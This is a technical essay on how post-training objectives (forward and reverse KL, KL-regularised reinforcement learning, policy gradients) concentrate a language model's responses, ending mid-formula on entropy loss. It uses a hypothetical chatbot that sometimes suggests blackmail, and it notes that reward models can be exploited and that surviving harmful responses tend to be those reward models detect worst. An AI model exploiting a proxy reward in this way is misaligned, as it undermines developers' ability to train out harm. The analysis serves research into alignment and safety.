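# Mode-seeking training objectives and the predictability and diversity of model values

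## Probability distributions over responses and the two directions of KL divergence

A large language model is a neural network that defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. The reply a user sees is one random draw from that distribution. Developers first fit the distribution to a large body of human writing, then reshape it in further rounds of training, together called post-training, to make helpful and harmless responses likely. Post-training usually concentrates probability on some kinds of response, while others become less likely or nearly disappear. Researchers call a training objective mode-seeking if it tends to concentrate a model on some of the modes, or clusters of responses, in the distribution it aims at, and mass-covering if it tends to spread the model over all of them. The usual explanation of this difference uses the two directions of the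 Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory.

### From tokens to whole responses

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, as Aboulalaâ calculates in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), so nobody could write the distribution down as a list. The network specifies it indirectly. At each position it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

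P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The software samples a response in the same order. It draws a first token, appends it to the text, has the network compute the probabilities for the next token, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The result is an exact sample from the distribution over whole responses.

Any particular long response is very improbable. Even if each of its tokens had probability 0.9, a given hundred-token text would turn up about once in 38,000 draws. It makes more sense to consider groups of similar responses, so "mode" here means a cluster of similar responses that holds a sizeable share of the probability, and "rare mode" means a cluster that holds very little.

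Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that a colleague has been taking money from the till, and asks what to do. Many of the possible responses advise reporting the colleague (view A). Many others advise talking to the colleague first (view B). A few suggest blackmail (harmful response C). Adding up the probabilities of the responses in each group might give 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. From here on, a model's "expressed values" are distributions of this kind, meaning the stances and choices it produces on questions of value and how often it produces each. The definition covers only the model's behaviour, not what, if anything, it believes or wants.

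Developers and users can change the distribution without retraining. The most common control is the temperature T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and as T grows, the probabilities become more equal. If A, B and C were single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 would turn 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 into about 0.70, 0.30 and 0.0002, while a temperature of 2 would give 0.52, 0.42 and 0.07. Real responses contain many tokens and temperature acts on each one separately, so its effect on a whole cluster is harder to calculate.

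Truncation methods such as top-p sampling remove some tokens completely, which no temperature above zero does. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically between 0.9 and 0.95, and discards the rest. Without truncation, if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature in their developer interfaces to 1.0, while DeepSeek uses 0.6 in its web interface. Several recent frontier models accept only the default setting. For those models, the shape of the distribution depends on training and the provider's choices, and users who want more variety have to get it through the prompt.

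### From pretraining to post-training

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous corpus, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a base model with a post-trained one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. The response from Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from Llama 3.1, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

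Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. This learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses sampled from its current version. The objective subtracts a penalty equal to a multiplier β times the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model, which is the model from which the stage started. A larger β gives the penalty more weight relative to the reward and so keeps the model closer to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) addresses the same optimisation problem but trains directly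 on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct.

The order and proportions of the training stages have changed a good deal. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 demonstrations, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs and a short RLVR stage on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning: SFT on reasoning samples, a long run of RLVR, SFT on about 800,000 samples, and finally reinforcement learning with both verifiable and preference rewards. Lambert writes that some 2026 recipes end with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which developers train several specialist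 models, then train one student to match their token probabilities on text the student has written. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers. Because a current chatbot is trained on several objectives in sequence, anyone who claims that its training objective is mode-seeking has to specify which stage they mean.

### Forward and reverse KL

Let p be the target distribution and q the model. The two divergences are

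Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

where the sums run over all responses y. Forward KL averages over what the target produces, so it grows large when the model gives very little probability to something the target makes common. Reverse KL averages over what the model produces, so it grows large when the model often produces something the target makes rare. A response that the model never gives adds nothing to the reverse KL, however common it is under the target. Both quantities are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

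Pretraining minimises a forward KL. To see why, let p be the distribution of the training data, in which each of N texts has weight 1/N. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(p‖q) = −H(p) − (1/N) Σ log q(yᵢ)

where H(p) is the entropy of the data, a measure of how spread out they are. Training cannot change H(p). The remaining term is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the training texts, and minimising it is what statisticians call maximum likelihood. Next-token training does exactly this, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. SFT uses the same loss on demonstrations, so it too minimises a forward KL, with the demonstrations as the target.

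Forward KL is practical for training on a corpus because it requires only samples from the target, and the corpus provides them. Reverse KL requires the probability that the target assigns to each response the model generates, which is unknown for human writing. This probability is available when the target is another model, so on-policy distillation can use reverse KL. It is also available, up to a normalising constant, when a formula defines the target, as in RLHF, where the optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by reward.

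Because base models are trained in the forward direction, their loss grows without limit as the probability they give to any text in the data approaches zero. Training therefore keeps some probability on everything in the corpus, including objectionable material. The loss penalizes text absent from the corpus only indirectly, through the probability that text takes from other text. Aboulalaâ attributes part of the tendency to hallucinate to this permissiveness, since a false sentence can be a plausible continuation.

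The till example shows how far the two directions can disagree. Take the earlier distribution as the target and compare three models with it, using natural logarithms:

| | View A | View B | Harmful response C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Model 3 | 0.606 | 0.3939 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

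By forward KL, Model 2 is much closer to the target than Model 1, even though it recommends blackmail far too often, three times in ten. Forward KL weights each response by its share of the target, which is only one in a hundred for blackmail, so the excess raises Model 2's score only by taking probability away from A and B. Model 1 has nearly lost view B, and that term alone contributes 0.39 × ln(0.39/0.01), or about 1.43. Reverse KL ranks the two models the other way round because it weights each response by the model's own probability. Blackmail now contributes 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.01), or about 1.02, to Model 2's score, while the loss of B, a legitimate view, barely affects Model 1's score because Model 1 hardly ever produces it.

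Neither formula takes harm into account. If the target had put 0.39 on blackmail and 0.01 on talking to the colleague, the arithmetic would have been the same. In Model 1, the narrowing lowered the probability of view B by 38 percentage points but left blackmail at 0.01, the same as in the target.

Model 3 keeps both views in their original proportion and makes blackmail a hundred times rarer. It scores far better than the other two models on both divergences. The two directions ranked Models 1 and 2 differently because both were poor approximations. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the textbook picture comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple, such as a single bell curve, to a complicated target. Minimising reverse KL then keeps the curve away from regions where the target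 is low, while minimising forward KL stretches it over everything. When they fitted a flexible distribution instead, minimising either divergence came close to reproducing the target. They consider large pretrained models flexible in this sense. If that is right, the direction of the KL is a weaker guide to what a language model will lose than the standard account suggests, and the shape of the target matters more.

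Real training stops short of the optimum, though, and the direction of KL may still matter there. *Distillation* is convenient for testing this because the target is a known model. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), reverse KL should leave a student with lower entropy than its teacher, but this tendency has a theoretical limit. As the teacher's distribution becomes flat, reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL and pushes the student's entropy up. The paper's language-model experiments showed no such average rise under reverse KL. "Reverse KL narrows the distribution" therefore looks like a decent rule of thumb for language-model students like these, though it is not a theorem.

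### What "collapse" refers to

An unwanted loss of variety is usually called mode collapse. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the writer janus, used the term for "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns" in GPT models. Since then, it has covered fewer distinct responses to one prompt, sameness across prompts, and sameness across models, which can occur separately.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured variety both within and across prompts. To measure it within prompts, they drew 16 responses to each of 500 inputs, scored the variety within each set, and averaged the scores. To measure it across prompts, they took one response per input and scored the variety of the pooled 500. In summarisation with a 7-billion-parameter model, RLHF gave much less variety than SFT within prompts,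 on measures of wording and of meaning, and only slightly less across prompts. A third measure, of logical contradiction between responses, showed no meaningful difference. The within-prompt and across-prompt scores can differ because a model that always gave the same summary of a given article would score badly within prompts but could still score well across them.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and compared the responses by converting each into a vector of numbers. Among the 25 models they report in detail, average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original comparison was with responses to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. They found that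 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs expressing different ideas still passed a similarity of 0.8, which the earlier paper had treated as convergence. Some sameness survives their criticism, since the original same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. They also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, followed by a long tail of less common images. Without a matched set of human answers, nobody can say how much of the sameness is excessive.

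The KL divergences above compare one model with one target on one prompt, so they directly concern only the variety among that model's responses to that prompt. If every chatbot answered the till question with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, each would give its users a range of advice, but the chatbots would not differ from one another.

The effect on safety depends on which responses the narrowing removes. It might produce something like Model 3, with both legitimate views intact and the blackmail nearly gone, or something like Model 1, with a legitimate view nearly gone and the blackmail as frequent as before. A tester who asked each model the question twenty times would most likely see no blackmail from either. This raises the question of whether concentrating a model's probability makes its safe behaviour more reliable or leaves rare dangerous behaviour in place and harder to find.

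## What KL-regularised reinforcement learning aims at

Whether post-training produces something like Model 3 or something like Model 1 depends in part on which distribution would score best on its objective. For RLHF, and for RLVR when developers keep the KL penalty, a short calculation gives that distribution exactly. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p_ref)

where q is the model in training, p_ref is the reference model and r(y) is the reward for response y. The first term is the average reward of the model's responses, and the penalty is a reverse KL.

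### Reward without a penalty

If β is zero, the objective is the average reward, weighted by the model's probabilities. Moving probability from a response with reward 0.99 to one with reward 1 raises this average until the first response has no probability left. If a single response has the highest reward, the optimal model gives that response every time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from problems such as poor exploration or a badly chosen reward. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal model would still have only one reply. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise identifies expected reward itself as the source of the pressure to collapse, which a KL penalty only opposes.

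When several responses tie for the highest reward, there are infinitely many optima. This is normal in RLVR, where a correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that repeats one correct answer scores as well as a model that spreads its probability over all of them. In the till example, if views A and B get a reward of 1 and blackmail gets 0, a model that always advises reporting the colleague scores 1, and so does any mixture of A and B. Some developers do train with β = 0, as Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) note in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, and their objective does not favour any of these models over the others.

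### Deriving the tilted target

With β above zero, each response becomes more expensive as the model gives it more often, because log [q(y)/p_ref(y)] rises with q(y). At the optimum, no transfer of probability from one response to another can improve the score. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) turns this condition into a formula using a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero gives

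r(y) − β (log [q(y)/p_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for q(y) gives the tilted target, written p_β here:

p_β(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z makes the results sum to one.

The same formula shows what training does on the way to the optimum. Rearranged, it reads r(y) = β log [p_β(y)/p_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective makes p_ref cancel and leaves

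J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p_β)

Since Z does not depend on q, raising J is the same as lowering KL(q‖p_β). KL-regularised reinforcement learning therefore minimises a reverse KL to the tilted target. This KL differs from the penalty, which measures divergence from the reference model.

The optimum is older than large language models, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) credits it to reinforcement-learning papers from 2010 onwards. Later work on language models builds on the interpretation of Korbak and colleagues, who treat the reference model as a prior, the factor exp(r(y)/β) as evidence and the tilted target as the Bayesian posterior. Aligning a model then involves two separate tasks, choosing a target distribution and approximating it, and either can fail while the other succeeds. Korbak and colleagues also credited the KL penalty with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model.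 Three years later, GX-Chen and colleagues used the same formula to argue that the objective itself often destroys diversity.

### Does reverse KL make the optimum narrow?

Because the objective amounts to a reverse KL divergence, many researchers conclude that it must be mode-seeking. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity under RLVR to this divergence, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also blame the choice of divergence.

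GX-Chen and colleagues' objection to the textbook picture also applies here. If the model is flexible enough to represent p_β, a perfect optimiser would reach it and reproduce every mode in the right proportion.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models an old behaviour and a new one as two bell curves, with a learner that can represent both. It proves that minimising reverse KL to a target containing both behaviours keeps both, while minimising forward KL to data on the new behaviour alone drives the old one's weight to zero. This runs against the usual labels, which call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. If the two behaviours never produce the same output, the forward loss includes the term log [1/(1 − w)], where w is the weight on the old behaviour, so any weight above zero increases the loss.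 The result illustrates that a mass-covering objective covers only what its target contains. It does not show that reverse KL preserves old behaviour better in general, because the two cases differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the KL.

### How reward gaps shape the target

If a model can reach its target, its diversity depends on the target's shape. GX-Chen and colleagues study that shape by comparing two responses at a time, which removes Z:

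log [p_β(y₁)/p_β(y₂)] = log [p_ref(y₁)/p_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

The first term on the right is the reference model's existing preference. The second is the reward gap divided by β, and since β is often small, a small gap can have an enormous effect. When two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. A model that solved this problem perfectly would give that response practically every time, so the loss of variety follows from the objective and doesn't require a flaw in the training algorithm.

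The table applies the formula to the till question, using the earlier distribution as the reference model and the same reward for all responses within a cluster.

| Rewards for A, B, C | β | View A | View B | Harmful response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.606 | 0.394 | 4.6 × 10^-7 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.1 | 0.807 | 0.193 | 6.1 × 10^-7 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | 6.2 × 10^-46 |
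| 1, 1, 1 | any | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0.9, 1 | 0.01 | 0.984 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the target is a more extreme version of Model 3. The two legitimate views stay in the same proportion to each other, while blackmail falls from one response in a hundred to about 460 in a billion. If the reward model instead scores reporting the colleague (view A) 0.1 higher than view B, the ratio of A to B rises from 1.5 to 4.2 at β = 0.1, and to about 34,000 at β = 0.01. At the smaller β, view B nearly vanishes, even though its reward is 0.9 out of 1.

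A developer who lowers β to make blackmail rarer therefore also magnifies the effect of every small difference in reward among acceptable answers. With these rewards, the gap between A and C is ten times the gap between A and B, so making C ten billion times rarer relative to A also makes B ten times rarer relative to A. The amount of legitimate variety lost for a given degree of safety depends on the ratio of the two gaps. If the reward separated harmful from harmless responses sharply but scored the harmless ones alike, the model would lose almost none.

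If two answers earn equal rewards, the target distribution keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whatever the value of β. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a correct answer that began 15 times as likely as another correct answer ended 15 times as likely. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't make the rarer correct answer more likely relative to the common one. An RLVR target can therefore be narrow even when all correct answers earn the same reward, because the reference model already heavily favoured one of them.

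The same rule preserves harmful responses that the reward model fails to penalise. If every response, including blackmail, gets a reward of 1, the target is identical to the reference model at any β. In the table's last row, blackmail gets 1 and view B gets 0.9. B almost disappears. Blackmail keeps its old ratio to A, so it gains part of the probability B loses and rises from 1% to 1.6%. The resulting distribution is close to Model 1, and is much narrower and slightly more dangerous than the reference model's.

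A rare response can even overtake a common one if its reward is higher. Two responses are equally likely under the target when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β (log p_ref(y₁) − log p_ref(y₂))

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated problem with two good modes. The first had reward 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and the second had reward 1 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts that the modes are equally probable at β ≈ 0.132, and the optimised distribution favoured the first mode at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10. They also used the condition to design a modified reward, MARA, that gives all good responses equal probability in the target distribution.

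In the till example, suppose that a faulty reward model scores blackmail 0.1 above view A. Blackmail starts out 60 times less likely than A, so the two become equally likely at β = 0.1/ln 60 ≈ 0.024. At β = 0.01, blackmail is about 370 times as likely as A. A strong penalty (a large β) would have kept blackmail rare, which is one reason developers may not want β to be very small even when they care little about variety.

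### Why a finite reward gap leaves a tail

Let r_max be the highest reward. Each term in Z is at most p_ref(y) · exp(r_max/β), and the reference probabilities sum to one, so Z is at most exp(r_max/β). Substituting this into the formula for the target gives a lower bound:

p_β(y) ≥ p_ref(y) · exp(−[r_max − r(y)]/β)

For blackmail with rewards 1, 1, 0 and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.01 × e^-10, or 4.5 × 10^-7, just under the exact value in the table. The bound is positive whenever the reference probability is positive, the reward gap is finite and β is positive. Language models meet the first condition, at least before truncation, because the softmax function gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. So at the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, a penalised response is rarer but still has a positive probability.

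*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same positivity and presents it as a guarantee against mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak in practice because a positive probability can be negligibly small. In the table's fourth row, view B has a probability of about 0.00003, and a user who asked the question every day for a decade would probably never see it. A bound of 10^-46 on the probability of a harmful response is likewise no practical concern. The important quantity is the size of the exponent, which depends on the reward gap and β together.

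To push the probability of a response y below ε, developers need the reward gap divided by β to be roughly ln [p_ref(y)/ε]. With a gap of 1, reducing the probability of blackmail from one in a hundred to one in a billion requires a β of about 0.06. Each further factor of ten adds only 2.3 to the required 1/β, so a small further reduction in β makes a harm much rarer, provided that the reward model gives it a lower reward. Dymetman suggests that developers specify the share of acceptable responses they want and calculate β from it, because the same β has different effects on different starting models. To reach 90% correct answers with rewards of 1 and 0, a model that starts at 10% needs β = 0.23, while one that starts at 50% needs β = 0.45.

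Clusters are more complicated because their members rarely all earn the same reward. Suppose that one blackmail response in a thousand is worded so tactfully that the reward model gives it 1, while the rest earn 0. This barely changes the average reward for blackmail, but at β = 0.1 it raises the cluster's total probability to about 10,600 per billion, 23 times higher than before. Tactful responses make up about 96% of that probability, because the exponential gives the few high-scoring members nearly all the weight. The harmful responses left in the target are therefore mostly those that the reward model is worst at detecting.

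As β approaches zero with rewards of 1 and 0, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with every zero-reward response deleted and the rest rescaled. In the till example, the filtered model gives A 0.606, B 0.394 and C 0. Reverse KL cannot be used to train directly towards this seemingly ideal target, because the divergence is infinite for any model that gives blackmail even a tiny probability, so a nearly perfect model scores the same as a terrible one.

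### Replacing the penalty with a forward KL

Some researchers have swapped the penalty for a forward KL, KL(p_ref‖q), hoping to preserve more of the reference model's modes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target. Its optimum is

p_fwd(y) = β p_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This formula assumes that some response the reference model can produce earns the highest reward.

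Training with this penalty also does not minimise a forward KL to any fixed target. A forward KL to a target h averages over h, and its derivative with respect to q(y) is −h(y)/q(y). In the penalised objective, only the penalty averages over a fixed distribution. The reward term averages over the model's own responses, and its derivative is r(y). For the derivative of the forward KL to match that of the whole objective, up to a scale and the constant that normalisation allows, h would have to contain q(y) multiplied by the reward. The target would then change whenever the model changed, unless every response earned the same reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* describes the objective as the sum of a reinforcement-learning term and a behaviour-cloning term, which imitates the reference model. The imitation term is mass-covering, but the reward term still pushes the model towards the highest-scoring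 responses.

This optimum also becomes arbitrarily concentrated as β approaches zero. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the probability outside the best strategy is at most β/Δ times what the reference model gave it, where Δ is the smallest reward gap between the best strategy and any other. GX-Chen and colleagues stress this similarity and argue that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

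However, probability falls exponentially with the gap divided by β under the reverse penalty, but only in inverse proportion to it under the forward penalty. With rewards 1, 0.9, 0 and β = 0.01, the forward penalty leaves view B at 3.7%, compared with 0.003% under the reverse penalty. With rewards 1, 1, 0 and β = 0.1, it leaves blackmail at about 0.09%, roughly 2,000 times as common as under the reverse penalty. At a fixed β, the forward penalty therefore keeps much more of both the legitimate view and the unwanted response in this example.

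### From the target to a trained model

These results describe a perfect optimiser with a known reward. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained on human comparisons, and Korbak and colleagues caution that it is only a proxy, which the model being trained can exploit. Annotators also often disagree. In two early RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, they agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. A reward gap of 0.1 between two reasonable views may mostly reflect who did the labelling, yet the target divides it by β as if it were exact.

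The KL penalty in the software may also differ from the one in the formula. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, may have estimated a forward KL where its designers meant a reverse one. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes choices of direction and estimator as scattered across the literature. Anyone predicting a model's final distribution from a published β would need to know which direction and estimator the developers used.

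Dymetman does not share GX-Chen and colleagues' view that language models are flexible enough to reach such targets. He points to proofs that, for some base models and some simple checks, no model that generates text token by token can match the filtered distribution. He expects small values of β to cause trouble in such cases, because memorising one correct answer is easy, but spreading probability over all correct answers in the right proportions requires coordination at every token.

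He illustrates this with a model small enough for exact calculation. It writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Each token is chosen based only on the one before, so the model has no access to the first token when it produces the last. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model gives about 49% to the other six correct sequences, which training largely eliminated. The best fit by forward KL kept much more of that variety, but only about 39% of its output was correct. For a model this limited, covering more of the correct sequences meant producing many more wrong ones, which is the trade-off in the textbook picture.

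Dymetman then gave the model access to both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the target exactly. Training still collapsed when β was small, although starting from a solution found at a larger β reduced the problem substantially. The till example suggests that this happens because the optimum scores barely higher than a collapsed model. With rewards 1, 1, 0 and β = 0.001, the optimum keeps both views and scores 0.99999, while a model that always advises reporting the colleague scores 0.9995. Kruszewski and colleagues similarly point out that the reward term increasingly dominates the gradient as β shrinks, so training comes to resemble plain reward maximisation even if the target is diverse.

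*ARMOR* (2026) reports that a reverse-KL penalty was not enough to keep reinforcement learning both stable and improving. During training, the forward KL from the reference model to the trained model rose sharply, a sign that the trained model had dropped responses the reference model gave. *ARMOR* attributes this to reverse KL being mode-seeking. But a concentrated target distribution would produce the same rise, so we can't tell from this measurement which explanation is right.

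An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of the target from the effects of training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Because the rewards are equal, the target keeps the base model's ratio between the two numbers at any β. Yet across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up producing a single number. In most runs that number was 1, which the base model already favoured. The target explains a lean towards 1, but it does not explain why the 2s disappeared, unless the base model hardly ever produced a 2. Sampling effects during training are a more likely cause.

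## How training concentrates probability in practice

In the experiment with 1s and 2s, almost every run stopped producing one of the numbers, even though the best-scoring model would have kept producing both. Training approaches its optimum in small steps, each computed from a limited sample of the model's own responses, and these steps can make a model narrower than its objective requires.

### The policy-gradient step

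Suppose a model chooses among a few whole responses and has one adjustable score, or logit, zᵢ for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

The average reward is J = Σ qₖ rₖ. Raising zᵢ raises qᵢ at the rate qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) and lowers every other qₖ at the rate qᵢqₖ. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂zᵢ = qᵢrᵢ − qᵢ Σ qₖrₖ = qᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the model's current mean reward. Policy-gradient training moves each logit by this amount times a learning rate. The difference rᵢ − r̄ is the response's advantage. The factor qᵢ appears because the model learns from its own samples, so a response that it gives five times as often contributes to five times as many updates.

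In a simple example, a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 and a wrong answer a probability of 0.4. Correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean reward is 0.6, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.4 and the wrong one −0.6. With a learning rate of 1, one update changes the logits by 0.20, 0.04 and −0.24 respectively. Although both correct answers received the same reward, the logit of the more likely one rose five times as much, and the ratio of their probabilities rises from 5 to about 5.9.

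If training continues in very small steps, the ratio reaches 33 by the time the wrong answer falls to 1%. The model then gives the more common correct answer 96% of the time and the rarer one 3%. The filtered model, which only deletes the wrong answer, would give them 83% and 17% of the time. The drift slows as the wrong answer disappears, because the advantages of both correct answers shrink towards zero.

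Random sampling adds to the problem. GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. A correct answer with probability 0.1 is absent from a group of eight 43% of the time. When it is absent, its logit doesn't change, while the more common correct answer can still gain probability.

A KL penalty pulls a lost answer back, but this pull is also multiplied by qᵢ. If the rarer answer's probability has fallen to 0.001 and β is 0.001, the expected step towards its proper share of 17% is about 0.000005, compared with the 0.04 it gained in the first step. An objective can therefore have a diverse optimum that training would take impractically long to reach, which may be what happened to the 2s.

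*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the same step but overstates the result in concluding that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, whatever the optimisation algorithm. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the corresponding result for the natural policy gradient, a variant in which each logit moves by the advantage alone. Under that rule, the logits of both correct answers would move by 0.4, and the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 5. The rich-get-richer effect between equally good answers therefore comes from the objective and the update rule together.

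*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect clearly under GRPO. In one experiment, an agent moved through a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. It found both early, then went to the one with 35 paths almost every time, despite a bonus for exploration. The paper's remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the share of attempts in the group that reached the same outcome. The researchers also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, on puzzles with several valid answers. With the remedy, the share of valid answers it found rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% on Boolean expressions.

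The remedy requires a program that can detect when two responses amount to the same outcome, which is easy for graphs but much harder for advice. The remedy is also sensitive to its settings. In one comparison on the causal graphs, doubling the group size from 16 to 32 cut recovery from 44% to 26%. Its optimum is more worrying for safety, because it gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. If the three responses in the till example received rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, blackmail would get 5% of the probability, however rare it was initially.

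### Responses that training never samples

The factor qᵢ also limits how well on-policy training can remove a harmful response. If a response has probability 10^-8, there is about a 99% chance that it never appears in a million samples. In that case, the reward model will not score the response, even if it could correctly classify it as harmful.

The probability of such a response can still change, because a real network has no separate logit for each response. The same parameters produce all of them, so punishing a common threat may also make a rare, similar one less likely. The objective does not guarantee the extent or even the direction of this generalisation, so a rare harmful response that shares features with well-rewarded responses could become more likely.

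The tilted target from the previous section is therefore a poor guide to how training affects very rare responses. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the target makes a penalised response about 22,000 times rarer relative to the best ones. Training can approach that reduction for blackmail that occurs in one in a hundred samples, because it is penalised many times. The target reduction is the same for a response with probability 10^-8, but training will almost never sample that response and so will almost never penalise it.

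The same problem applies to good responses. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training can only learn from outputs that already have non-negligible probability under the base model. SFT does not have this restriction. For a single prompt, the SFT step for a response is its share of the demonstrations minus its current probability, qᵢ, so a response that makes up 39% of the demonstrations has a step of about 0.39 even if the model hardly ever gives it. But the step for an undemonstrated response is −qᵢ, which is tiny when the response is rare. To push down a rare harmful response directly, developers have to find or write it and add it to the training data.

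### Entropy loss during reinforcement learning

Researchers usually track narrowing during RL by measuring entropy, averaged over the model's next-token choices. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, by default without a KL penalty to the reference model. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy R and entropy H followed the curve R = −a exp(H) + b, with a and b fitted to each model. This implies that accuracy peaks at b − a, when entropy reaches zero, though Cui and colleagues caution that other training set-ups have shown different patterns.

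They explain the decline with a formula for small steps:

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log q, q · advantage)

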